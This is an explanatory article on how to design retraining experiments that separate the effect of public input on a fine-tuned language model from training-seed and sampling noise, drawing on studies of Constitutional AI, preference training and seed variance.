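# Separating the effect of changed public input from training and sampling noise in fine-tuned models

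## What a retraining test of public input compares

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide how the models should behave, including when to refuse a request, how to handle a political question, and what tone to take. In recent years some developers have put such questions to members of the public, who vote on proposed rules or rate sample responses, and researchers have trained models on the results. Researchers use a retraining test to find out whether the public's input changed the model. They train again with different public input, keep everything else the same, and compare how the resulting models behave.

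A retraining test of public input shows what the model would have been like under other input, an approach called counterfactual retraining. An input set is the votes, statements, ratings or preferences behind one version of the training. A run is one complete execution of the training procedure, and it produces one model. An arm is all the runs that share an input set. The simplest test compares two input sets, so it has two arms, A and B.

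Training involves chance. The computer shuffles the training examples and sets some starting values using random generators, which start from a number called the seed. Changing the seed produces a different model even when the data stays the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes the fine-tuning of a model with 35 billion adjustable parameters, reports that variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe tested. So when a model trained on input set A behaves differently from one trained on input set B, the difference in public input may have played no part.

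Many consultations stop before training. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers, and the company used their rankings and reasons to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Prabhu (2026) found in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that AI agents deliberating on behalf of individuals reliably moved a policy toward the preferences they represented. Both cases concern changes to a text, and whether the text then changes a model is a separate question. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, for example, it warned that their outputs might not always live up to it.

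### From statements to principles

Public input reaches a model's behavior by two main routes, the first of which is written rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed a method of the same name, in which a language model replaces people in judging which answers are harmful, guided by a short list of principles. To include the public, someone has to turn what people said into those principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had American adults vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers kept the statements that won agreement across opinion groups, merged duplicates by hand, and reworded what was left as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

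Training then uses the principles in two stages. In the first, Bai and colleagues started with a model that followed instructions but had no training against harm, and gave it prompts that tend to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticized its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a huge general body of text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model estimated which better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The researchers used these comparisons to train a preference model, a network that gives any answer a score. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers scored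 higher.

Only part of the data on this route depends on the principles. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 182,831 comparisons about harm, generated using the principles, and 135,296 about helpfulness, made by human raters. About 43 percent of the comparisons would therefore have been the same under any constitution. They also varied the number of principles and saw no significant change in how harmless the rewritten answers were. This is weak evidence about public input, because many of their 16 principles were similar and adding a near-duplicate gives the model no new instruction. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a different constitution must produce visibly different behavior.

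### From ratings to preference data

In the second route, people rate or rank actual answers, and developers train on the ratings without written rules. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimize the language model by having it generate answers and rating those answers with the reward model. The reward model serves the same function as the preference model in Constitutional AI, but their training labels come from different sources.

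Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to ordinary supervised training. An advantage of DPO for a retraining test is that there is one fewer network to train, though its runs will not necessarily agree more closely.

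Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers turned the ratings into preference data and trained separate models on data from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives, using an equal number of ratings from each group.

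They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it to freeze the original weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, and train only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. One matrix starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the correction is initially zero. Two LoRA runs with different seeds therefore start with identical behavior and diverge only as training proceeds.

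Turning ratings into training data is part of the procedure, so it has to be done the same way in both arms. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters, and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity nearly six times as much as keeping only the unanimous cases. If a test changed both the public and the rule for merging ratings, it would be impossible to tell which change caused a difference between the models.

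### One model and the procedure that made it

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains one model on input set A and another on input set B, using a different seed for each, and asks both the same 500 questions. The first gives a balanced answer to 62 percent of them and the second to 68 percent. The developer tests both models again the next week with more questions, and the gap holds. Anyone choosing between these two models can rely on that difference. But if further runs on input set A would have landed anywhere between 58 and 70 percent, two models trained on the same public's input could easily have shown a gap as large and stable as this one. The developer could discover this by training more models on the same input, but not by asking the existing two more questions.

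Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe the distinction as one between an artifact, which is a particular trained model, and a procedure, which is everything that produced it, including the architecture, the training data, the method of setting initial weights and the loss function that training minimizes. Much published research on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, used a single checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights. Sellam and colleagues trained the model 25 times with different seeds and released the checkpoints so that other researchers could see whether a finding held for BERT in general or only for the copy they had.

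A claim that public input changed a model's behavior is a claim about the procedure, with the input set as the part that varies. The quantity to estimate is therefore an average over seeds. Write $Y(A,s)$ for the behavioral score of the model that results from input set A and seed $s$. The effect of replacing A with B is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s[Y(B,s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[Y(A,s)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ stands for the average over all the seeds one might have used. Nobody can train on every seed. Researchers train a limited number of models per arm and take the difference between the two averages as an estimate of $\Delta$.

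*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives the same quantity differently. It treats each run as drawing one model from a distribution determined by the dataset, and defines mean influence as the difference between the averages of two such distributions. This measure misses changes in spread. In a small regression task in the paper, removing one training example moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, one public's input could leave the average refusal rate unchanged but make the rate in any one run far less predictable. *f-INE* (2025) would register such a change because it defines influence more broadly, as how easily one can tell outcomes with the data from outcomes without it. *Datamodels* (2022) also considers the whole distribution of models. The difference in averages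 is narrower than either, but it is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether consulting the public made a difference, and it takes fewer runs to estimate than the full shape of two distributions.

Developers release a single model, not an average, so anyone who wants to know how the released model behaves should test that model. The average over seeds is for testing a different claim, that the model behaves as it does because of what people said. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) treats a run as one possible outcome among many. It accepts that picking any one of the models is reasonable if they vary little, but warns that individual outcomes may still differ.

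Comparing successive releases is even worse, because much more than the seed has changed between them. When OpenAI introduced a revised Model Spec, it reported that adherence had improved significantly since its best system of the previous May. It thought some of the improvement might come from policy changes and most of it from better alignment training. That is a sensible interpretation by people who knew the systems, but the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed.

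### Where the variation comes from

At least five things can move a behavioral score when the public's views have not changed.

1. The people consulted. A second sample of the same public would not say quite the same things. In the data of Ali and colleagues about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases, so three other raters could often have produced a different label.

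2. Training. The seed fixes such things as the order of the examples and the initial values of new weights. It does not always fix the outcome: *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* describes models that share a software seed and still differ, because hardware adds randomness of its own. In Constitutional AI chance also enters earlier, since the principle behind each comparison is a random draw and the answers under comparison are samples. A run on that route should start from the constitution. Starting from a finished dataset would freeze one lucky or unlucky draw and treat it as part of the public's input.

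3. Response sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words (more exactly, to tokens, which may be parts of words), and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable one each time. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so one model can answer one prompt in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by sending each of several thousand requests five times, and the responses varied although nothing in the request had changed.

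4. The prompts. Bai and colleagues computed one of their harmfulness scores from 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. So many responses leave little sampling noise, but another 64 prompts might have ranked the models differently.

5. The grader, meaning the person, program or language model that turns responses into scores. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time. Instructions to human graders matter too. Bai and colleagues told theirs to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, and the gap in harmlessness between two kinds of model came out much smaller than in their earlier work. They put this down mainly to the new instructions, though they had also changed the company that supplied the workers.

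Collecting more responses from each model reduces only sampling noise. An experiment with one training run per arm cannot separate training noise from the effect of the changed public input.

### Three statistical terms

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten fine-tuning runs of a text classifier, identical except for the seed, had an average accuracy of 0.697 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.139. Someone who trained that classifier only once might have reported 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the seed.

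The standard error is the standard deviation the average would have across many repeats of the whole experiment, and it shrinks as the number of runs in each experiment grows. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if changing the input had no effect.

Sometimes the difference between retrained models is so large that it hardly needs a statistical test. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on several altered versions of its training text and on a control version, with five seeds each. The arm trained on text with amplified evidence for a grammatical habit shifted by 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the control arm shifted by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The smallest shift among the amplified runs was 0.66, and the largest among the control runs was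 0.06. However, the researchers designed the altered text to change one habit, and input from a cross-section of the public seldom favors one direction so strongly.

Both the standard error and the p-value depend on what counts as a repetition. *Persuasion Index* runs its classifier's significance tests on a single run, with seed 42. The p-values therefore concern whether that particular model would do better or worse than its rival on new test items, and they do not account for the spread of 0.139 between runs. A p-value for public input has to treat both runs and prompts as repetitions. Sellam and colleagues published a resampling method for this purpose, the Multi-Bootstrap, with their 25 models.

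## Choosing which input sets to compare

A test that counts both runs and prompts as repetitions still treats the participants as fixed. Its designer has to choose input set B, and that choice determines what the result can mean. "Did the public's input change the model?" could be a question about leaving out one group, asking people in a different country, or having the same people vote the other way.

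### Ways of changing the input

Removing a group's contributions tests whether the model depends on that group's participation, but it also reduces the amount of input. A developer who drops the 200 participants over 65 from a consultation of 1,000 should therefore train another arm without 200 participants picked at random. If both removals move the model equally far in the same direction, the change is not specific to the loss of the older participants' views.

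Where a consensus rule stands between the votes and the training, removal can have a surprising effect. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated chances that a random member of each opinion group agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

They had two opinion groups, and a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other agree with a statement. It scores 0.675 and stays out. Without the second group it would score 0.90 and go in, although nobody has changed their mind. Each group holds something close to a veto under this rule, so removing a group mostly lets statements in. (The real outcome would be messier, because the software finds the groups by clustering people's votes and would sort the remaining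 participants afresh.)

Replacing one public with another comes closest to testing whether it matters who gets asked, which is usually what people want to know. Ali and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, and Huang and colleagues similarly compared a constitution from the American public with one that Anthropic had compiled. This change is also the hardest to interpret, because two publics differ not only in their opinions but also in the topics they raise, how much they agree among themselves and how they phrase things. They may also differ less than expected. Roughly half the concepts in Huang and colleagues' two constitutions overlapped.

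Reversing the votes on chosen statements changes the opinions while keeping the participants, topics and amount of input the same. How well this works depends on how the votes are used in training. With ratings, a reversal swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which trains the model toward the opposite preference. With a consensus rule, a reversal makes a popular statement unpopular, so it drops out of the constitution, but researchers who want the opposite principle included have to write it themselves.

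A true reversal is a much stronger change than a removal. *Datamodels* measured the difference in image classifiers trained on 50,000 images. For about half the test images, removing some 200 to 250 chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong, and so was mislabeling 35. Removal only takes evidence away, while a wrong label adds evidence for the wrong answer. Reversal is therefore a good check that an experiment can detect an effect. If reversing the votes on several central statements does not measurably change the model, a null result from a subtler change means very little. But a large effect of reversal is weak evidence that realistic disagreements matter, since real publics seldom hold exactly opposite views.

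A developer can also vary a group's weight in steps, for instance giving it 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the input while keeping the total fixed. If the group's opinions drive the behavior, the score should rise or fall steadily with the weight. Chance can easily produce a gap between two arms, but if weight made no difference, the averages of all five arms would fall in the predicted order only one time in 120. With a consensus cut-off, the score might stay flat for three steps and then jump, because a statement is either in the constitution or out of it. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that would respond more smoothly, which is to keep every statement and weight it in training by its consensus score.

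The last option is to draw many random subsets of participants and work out afterwards whose presence mattered. *Datamodels*, in 2022, did this with images in place of people. The researchers trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of the training images. For every test image they then fitted a simple formula,

$$\hat{f} = \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j z_j,$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the predicted output of the classifier, $z_j$ is 1 if training image $j$ was in the subset and 0 if it was not, and the weight $\theta_j$ estimates how much that image contributes. On new random subsets the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average outcome of actual training. They also correlated at 0.96 with the measured effects of removing particular sets of images, which is the kind of question a retraining test asks.

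The method estimates every contribution at once from the same models, but it needs many of them. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a language model takes far longer. A practical version would group participants into blocks, say twelve regions, and train a few dozen models on random halves of the blocks. The formula would probably fit ratings better than consensus scores, because it assumes that each block adds the same amount whichever other blocks are present, and that isn't true under a veto.

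### Predicting the direction

A difference between arms is more convincing if the researchers predicted its direction beforehand. The GPT-2 experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* is a good example. It concerns verbs like "donate." English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books." The researchers measured, in bits per word, how much less probable GPT-2 rated the unconventional form, and then fine-tuned the model on sentences that changed how common each form was. Each arm used 5,000 sentences.

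| Arm | Change to the training sentences | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Conventional form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Unconventional form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control | Balanced sentences for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

All three changes moved the score in the expected direction. Scores for untargeted verbs shifted by only 0.02, so the effect was not just a general change in the model's tolerance for odd sentences. An experiment on public input could use almost the same design. If the chosen statements ask for balanced answers on politics, the amplified arm should produce more of them and the reversed arm fewer, while answers to cooking questions should stay the same.

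The reversed and amplified arms did not have equal and opposite effects. The researchers had expected this from a theory of grammar in which hearing the conventional form does more to rule out its rival than hearing the rival does to restore it. But they concede that the cause could also be GPT-2's original training data, which already contained mostly conventional forms, so that the amplified arm reinforced an existing tendency while the reversed arm worked against it. The reversed arm also moved less than the attenuated one, which is odd because its sentences leaned further away from the conventional form. A chatbot also has strong tendencies before fine-tuning, such as caution about medical advice. Votes for more caution and votes for less may well move it by different amounts, so it is safer to predict only the direction of each arm's effect than to predict that the effects will be equal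 and opposite.

### The placebo arm

Suppose a model trained on German input refuses more requests than one trained on American input. Before attributing the difference to nationality, it helps to know how much models trained on two samples of Americans would have differed. Researchers can measure this with a placebo arm, in which they randomly split one public into halves, carry each half through the whole procedure separately, and train several models on each half's input. Because both halves come from the same population, any difference in average behavior beyond what training noise would explain must come from which individuals landed in which half.

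Changing the seed cannot show what would have happened with different training text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for example, every run used the same text, so the spread between those runs does not include the effect of changing it.

Some older evidence suggests that the data matter more than the seed. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five machine-learning tasks, with 200 repetitions for each source. Resampling the data changed the scores most, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. However, each resampling also changed the test items, and the limited number of test items accounted for the variation fairly well. The comparison therefore overstates how much the training sample matters, possibly by a lot. A placebo arm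 that uses the same prompts for both halves avoids this problem.

The split has to be by person, because shuffling individual votes or ratings puts the same people in both halves and makes the halves more alike than two real samples would be. Splitting by person can leave some answers with ratings in only one half. An answer with three raters, about the average in Ali and colleagues' data, has a one in four chance that all of them land in the same half. A fair comparison uses only the answers rated in both halves.

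Half of a public is also a smaller sample than the whole. If the choice of $n$ participants contributes a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ to a behavioral score, the difference between two full samples has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ from this source, and the difference between two halves has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. The halves will typically differ by about 1.4 times as much as two full samples, which could make a real effect look small by comparison. The simplest remedy is to use half-size samples in the real comparison too.

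Splitting the votes after a consultation has ended also misses the chance variation in which statements people submit. Huang and colleagues' 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements for one another to vote on. Two halves of that group would have voted on the same list, while two separate consultations would have produced two lists. A developer who plans ahead can randomly assign people to two separate conversations, so that the placebo includes this variation too. With a finished dataset, the developer can at least repeat the split several times, since any one split may be unusually even or uneven.

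The same idea applies to the editing. Three researchers on Huang and colleagues' team independently merged similar statements and then settled their disagreements, but another three people might have merged them differently. A second team could write a constitution from the same votes, and training a model on it would show how much of a difference between arms could come from the editors.

### What must stay equal

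Ali and colleagues matched the number of ratings from each group and drew on the same pool of prompts and answers for everyone, so no group could shift the model merely by rating different topics. That is a good start, but filtering the ratings afterward can still leave the groups with unequal amounts of training data. If the study had used only the answers on which all of a group's raters agreed, few answers would have remained, and more would have remained for a group whose members tend to agree. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, Black raters reached 0.44 for toxicity and White raters 0.35. The model trained on Black participants' ratings would probably have had more training examples, and it might have changed more for that reason alone.

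Side effects of this kind can be bigger than the effect of opinion. Models that Ali and colleagues trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Taking a majority vote instead of keeping every rating shrank the reduction in toxicity by 0.084, from 0.242 to 0.158. Converting the five-point ratings to agree or disagree, and dropping the neutral ones, shrank it by 0.044, from 0.242 to 0.198.

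If the arms have different amounts of data, training for the same number of passes produces more weight updates on the larger set, while training for the same number of updates repeats each example in the smaller set more often. Randomly cutting the larger set to the size of the smaller one makes it possible to match both passes and updates.

On the constitutional route, researchers can match the lists of principles by length or by consensus score. Huang and colleagues matched them by length, counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and then adding the public's statements in order of consensus until that list also had 95. They also used the same training steps, prompts and seeds for both models. With a fixed length, a divided public has to fill its list with statements that have less support, while a fixed consensus score gives a more united public a longer constitution. Either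 choice is acceptable, but both arms have to use the same one.

Two constitutions with the same number of principles can still emphasize ideas differently, because training draws principles at random and an idea that appears in several of them is drawn more often. Anthropic's constitution contained repetition (the word "harmless" appears six times), while the researchers had removed duplicates from the public's.

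The choice of principles can affect a model's scores considerably even when no opinion has changed. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them, which a statistical method had picked out as stable and not redundant. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), the first model scored 0.580 and the second 0.679. They trained only one model on each list, so some of the difference may be training noise, and the short list differed in content as well as length. Still, a developer who saw such a gap between models trained on two publics' constitutions would be tempted to attribute it to the publics' beliefs.

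The wording of a principle also affects the results. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of answers using one principle at a time, and compared its choices with people's. Positive wording ("most reliable" instead of "least unreliable") raised the odds of a match by 27 percent. If a negatively worded principle matched people's choices 55 percent of the time, positive wording would raise that to about 61 percent. This effect is hard to correct for because the pattern reversed after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models did well on negatively worded principles about caution and neutrality, and badly on positively worded, abstract ones about ethics and rights.

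In Huang and colleagues' comparison, more than half of the public's principles encouraged good behavior, while Anthropic's put more stress on avoiding bad behavior. The two models could therefore differ because of what the public wanted or because of how it phrased its principles. Phrasing can count as part of the public's contribution if the question is what happens when a developer consults the public. But if the question is whether the public's opinions changed the model, someone who does not know which list is which should rewrite both in the same style. A language model can do much of the rewriting. Kyrychenko and colleagues used two fixed prompts to standardize 185 principles, checked the results by hand, and found that 88.5 percent needed no correction.

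Format is harder to match when the input sets come from existing collections. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a model's cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate, come from its original training or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, Flan and Tulu-2, using three seeds per combination. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, while preserving Flan's mix of tasks. They could not remove the difference in format, since Flan consists of single questions and answers and Tulu-2 of longer conversations.

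Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. On a measure of how cleanly a grouping separates the models, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, and only the first was statistically significant. The mismatch in format does little to weaken this conclusion, because content and format together still mattered less than the base model. If the instruction data had mattered more, it would have been unclear whether its content or its format was responsible.

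Itzhak and colleagues' result is only weak evidence that public input will have small effects, because nobody wrote either collection to change these biases. It is a stronger reason to repeat a retraining test on a second base model before claiming that an effect is general.

### Checking that the change reached the training data

Training is the expensive step, so it makes sense to check first whether the change in input is still present after the earlier steps. The first is moderation. Huang and colleagues kept 275 statements for voting. They removed duplicates and nonsense, but also proposals such as having the AI report illegal activity, because no constitution can give a model that ability. If two publics disagreed mainly about such proposals, moderation would remove most of the difference between their inputs.

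Aggregation can also hide a change in input completely. If 95 percent of one opinion group and 90 percent of the other support a statement, its consensus score is 0.855. If support in the second group falls to 80 percent, the score drops to 0.76, which is still above the cut-off, so the constitution does not change. Rewriting then removes more of the differences. Huang and colleagues merged a statement about thoughtful and truthful answers with another about helping people honestly, so a public that proposed only the first and a public that proposed only the second might well have ended up with much the same principle.

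Two constitutions that read differently may still produce nearly the same training data. To check, a developer can have the labeling model judge a fixed sample of answer pairs under each constitution and count how often the preferred answer changes. Some preferences would change even if the constitution stayed the same. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models apply the same principles to the same pairs more than once. When a model judged a principle relevant both times, it favored the same answer only about 80 percent of the time.

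The developer therefore also needs to label the sample twice under constitution A. If relabeling 1,000 pairs under A flips 200 preferences, then a switch to constitution B that flips 210 has barely changed the data, while one that flips 350 has changed them substantially. The direction of the flips matters as much as their number, because 200 flips that cancel out teach the model very little, while 200 that all favor the more cautious answer could noticeably change its behavior.

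The labeling model has to be the same in both arms. Clifford and colleagues found that two different models, given the same principle, favored the same answer only about 72 percent of the time. Different models also extracted different principles from the same preference data. If a developer uses a language model to turn public input into principles and upgrades it between arms, the effect of the upgrade could be mistaken for the effect of different public input.

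Sometimes the two input sets yield the same constitution or the same preference data. Both arms would then draw their models from the same distribution, so the developer knows without training any models that the true effect $\Delta$ is zero, and further runs would only measure training noise. The identical result also shows that the rules for moderating, combining and rewriting the public's input cancelled the change. The developer would have to alter those rules for the change to reach the model.

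## Measuring how much runs differ when only the seed changes

When two input sets lead to different training data, the developer still needs to know how large a gap in a behavioral score training noise alone could produce. The developer can measure this by retraining several times on the same input and changing only the seed. The spread of the score across these runs is the seed baseline.

To measure the baseline, a developer takes the arm with the original input and does the following:

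1. Fix everything except the seed, including the input set, starting checkpoint, code, training settings and type of hardware.
2. Write down a list of new seeds and train one model with each.
3. Score every model on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and the same grader.
4. For each behavioral measure, report every run's score as well as the average, the standard deviation and the range.
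5. Only then look at the models trained on changed input.

The order matters because someone who already knows that the new input raised refusals by five points can easily find a reason to discard the one baseline run that refused unusually often. If a run is visibly broken and the developer would never release such a model, it makes sense to drop the run and train a replacement, as long as the rule for dropping runs is written down beforehand and applies to both arms.

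The measured spread between seeds should exclude the seed used during development. Developers often try many settings with one seed and keep whatever scores best, so that seed's score is partly luck. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences, reports the development seed separately and calculates the spread from three new seeds. On those three, the new method beat the old one by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points.

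### A Greek reasoning model trained three times

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows what can happen when researchers measure the variation between seeds late. They were fine-tuning a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek, but its score on mathematics, commonsense and logic barely changed. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the examples and the random starting values of the LoRA matrices. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so sampling added no noise.

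| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7 points. No change of data or recipe had moved the score by as much as 7.7 points, so the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They could not have seen the problem from the error bar that papers usually report, which is about 3.4 points either way for a test of this size and covers only the choice of test questions.

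Much of the trouble with seed 43 came from the model answering "unknown" when a statement was true. In the logic test, the model has to label each statement true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements it labeled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its handling of the other two categories hardly changed. This should worry anyone testing public input, because a tendency to hedge is the sort of behavior that people might vote for or against.

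Other behavior varied much less between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, though this is weak evidence of stability because a score near its maximum has little room to vary. The typical length of their reasoning had plenty of room to vary, but stayed between 132 and 152 words. The same set of runs can therefore show little seed variation in one behavior and a lot in another. Here, a change of 20 percentage points in format failures would mean little, while a change of 50 words in length would be hard to attribute to the seed.

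Large variation between seeds also weakens claims of no effect. The researchers compared 15,607 training examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning with the same number picked at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, respectively, and they concluded that selection has no effect. But if each run has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 6.2, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of several points in either direction.

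One effect on accuracy did exceed the noise between runs, but it took many runs to establish. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine that also had a second phase of ordinary conversation averaged 66.7. Fewer than one in a thousand random regroupings of the 15 models would produce a gap that large. However, the two groups also differed in the versions of the data they used. When the researchers compared models only within the same version, the p-value rose to 0.125, though so few regroupings were possible that the smallest attainable value was 0.0625.

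### How uncertain the spread itself is

Three runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval for the true value $\sigma$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ observed runs and the two $\chi^2$ values are the upper and lower cut-offs of the chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs the cut-offs are 7.38 and 0.051. The Greek study's 4.4 points could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

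The interval stretches much further up than down because three runs can easily fall close together by luck. In fact a standard deviation from three runs comes out below the true value about 63 percent of the time. More runs help quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Number of runs | 95% interval if the observed standard deviation is 4.4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
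| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

These intervals may still be too narrow, because training noise may not be normally distributed. Two of the Greek runs landed near 76 and one fell to 68.7, which looked to the researchers more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. If one run in three fails this way, a developer who trains three models will see no failures about 30 percent of the time. If the researchers had used only seeds 42 and 44, they would have found a difference of 0.2 points and thought their test was extremely precise. Publishing every score helps because an even scatter and one bad run can produce the same standard deviation.

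A developer with a limited number of runs can estimate the spread between seeds better by combining results from several arms. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* with models trained on answers to opinion surveys. They varied the share of answers that matched the majority view among Democrats rather than Republicans, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They trained with three seeds at each of the 11 shares and calculated a standard deviation for each share. They then averaged the squares of these standard deviations and took the square root.

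With 11 independent sets of three runs, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.4 times the estimate, compared with 6.3 times for a single set. The researchers used the same three seeds at every share, so the sets were not fully independent and the real gain was smaller. Combining the sets also assumes that the arms are about equally noisy.

### Comparing seeds with a deliberate change

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, included the seed in their experimental design. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters and examined how unequally it served different groups of speakers. They deliberately varied compression, meaning how many pieces of audio information reach the language model per second. Their experiment did not involve public input, and its percentages would not apply to one that did, but the same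 design could vary input sets instead of compression levels.

Their main measure was the normalized gap. It takes the word error rate of the worst-served group, subtracts that of the best-served group, and divides by the overall rate. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three compression levels and three seeds. With every seed present at every level, the variation in the nine scores $y_{ij}$ splits into parts:

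$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y})^2 = 3\sum_i(\bar{y}_{i\cdot}-\bar{y})^2 + 3\sum_j(\bar{y}_{\cdot j}-\bar{y})^2 + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $\bar{y}_{i\cdot}$ is the average for seed $i$, $\bar{y}_{\cdot j}$ is the average for compression level $j$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all nine. The seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in gaps between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3 percent. When the researchers randomly shuffled the seed labels within each compression level, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred produced a seed share that large.

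The 85.3 percent figure may be somewhat high. The researchers chose this main measure before seeing any results, but planned to replace it unless seeds varied it at least 1.5 times as much as compression did. The pattern also did not hold for gender or age. Compression accounted for 87.5 percent of the variation in the gap between genders and 90.8 percent for age, while the seed accounted for 9.4 and 4.9 percent.

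Studies like this usually compute error bars with the bootstrap, which resamples the test recordings to estimate how much the score depends on which recordings were used. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the 95 percent bootstrap interval for one model was 1.76 points wide, while the scores of six models that differed only in seed spanned 4.68 points. More test data would not have closed that gap. In a separate test of accents, increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but only reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 1.273 to 1.219.

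Ordinary quality checks did not reveal the problem either. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the varied ones. A developer therefore can't assume that runs with nearly equal validation scores will behave alike on the questions the public was asked about.

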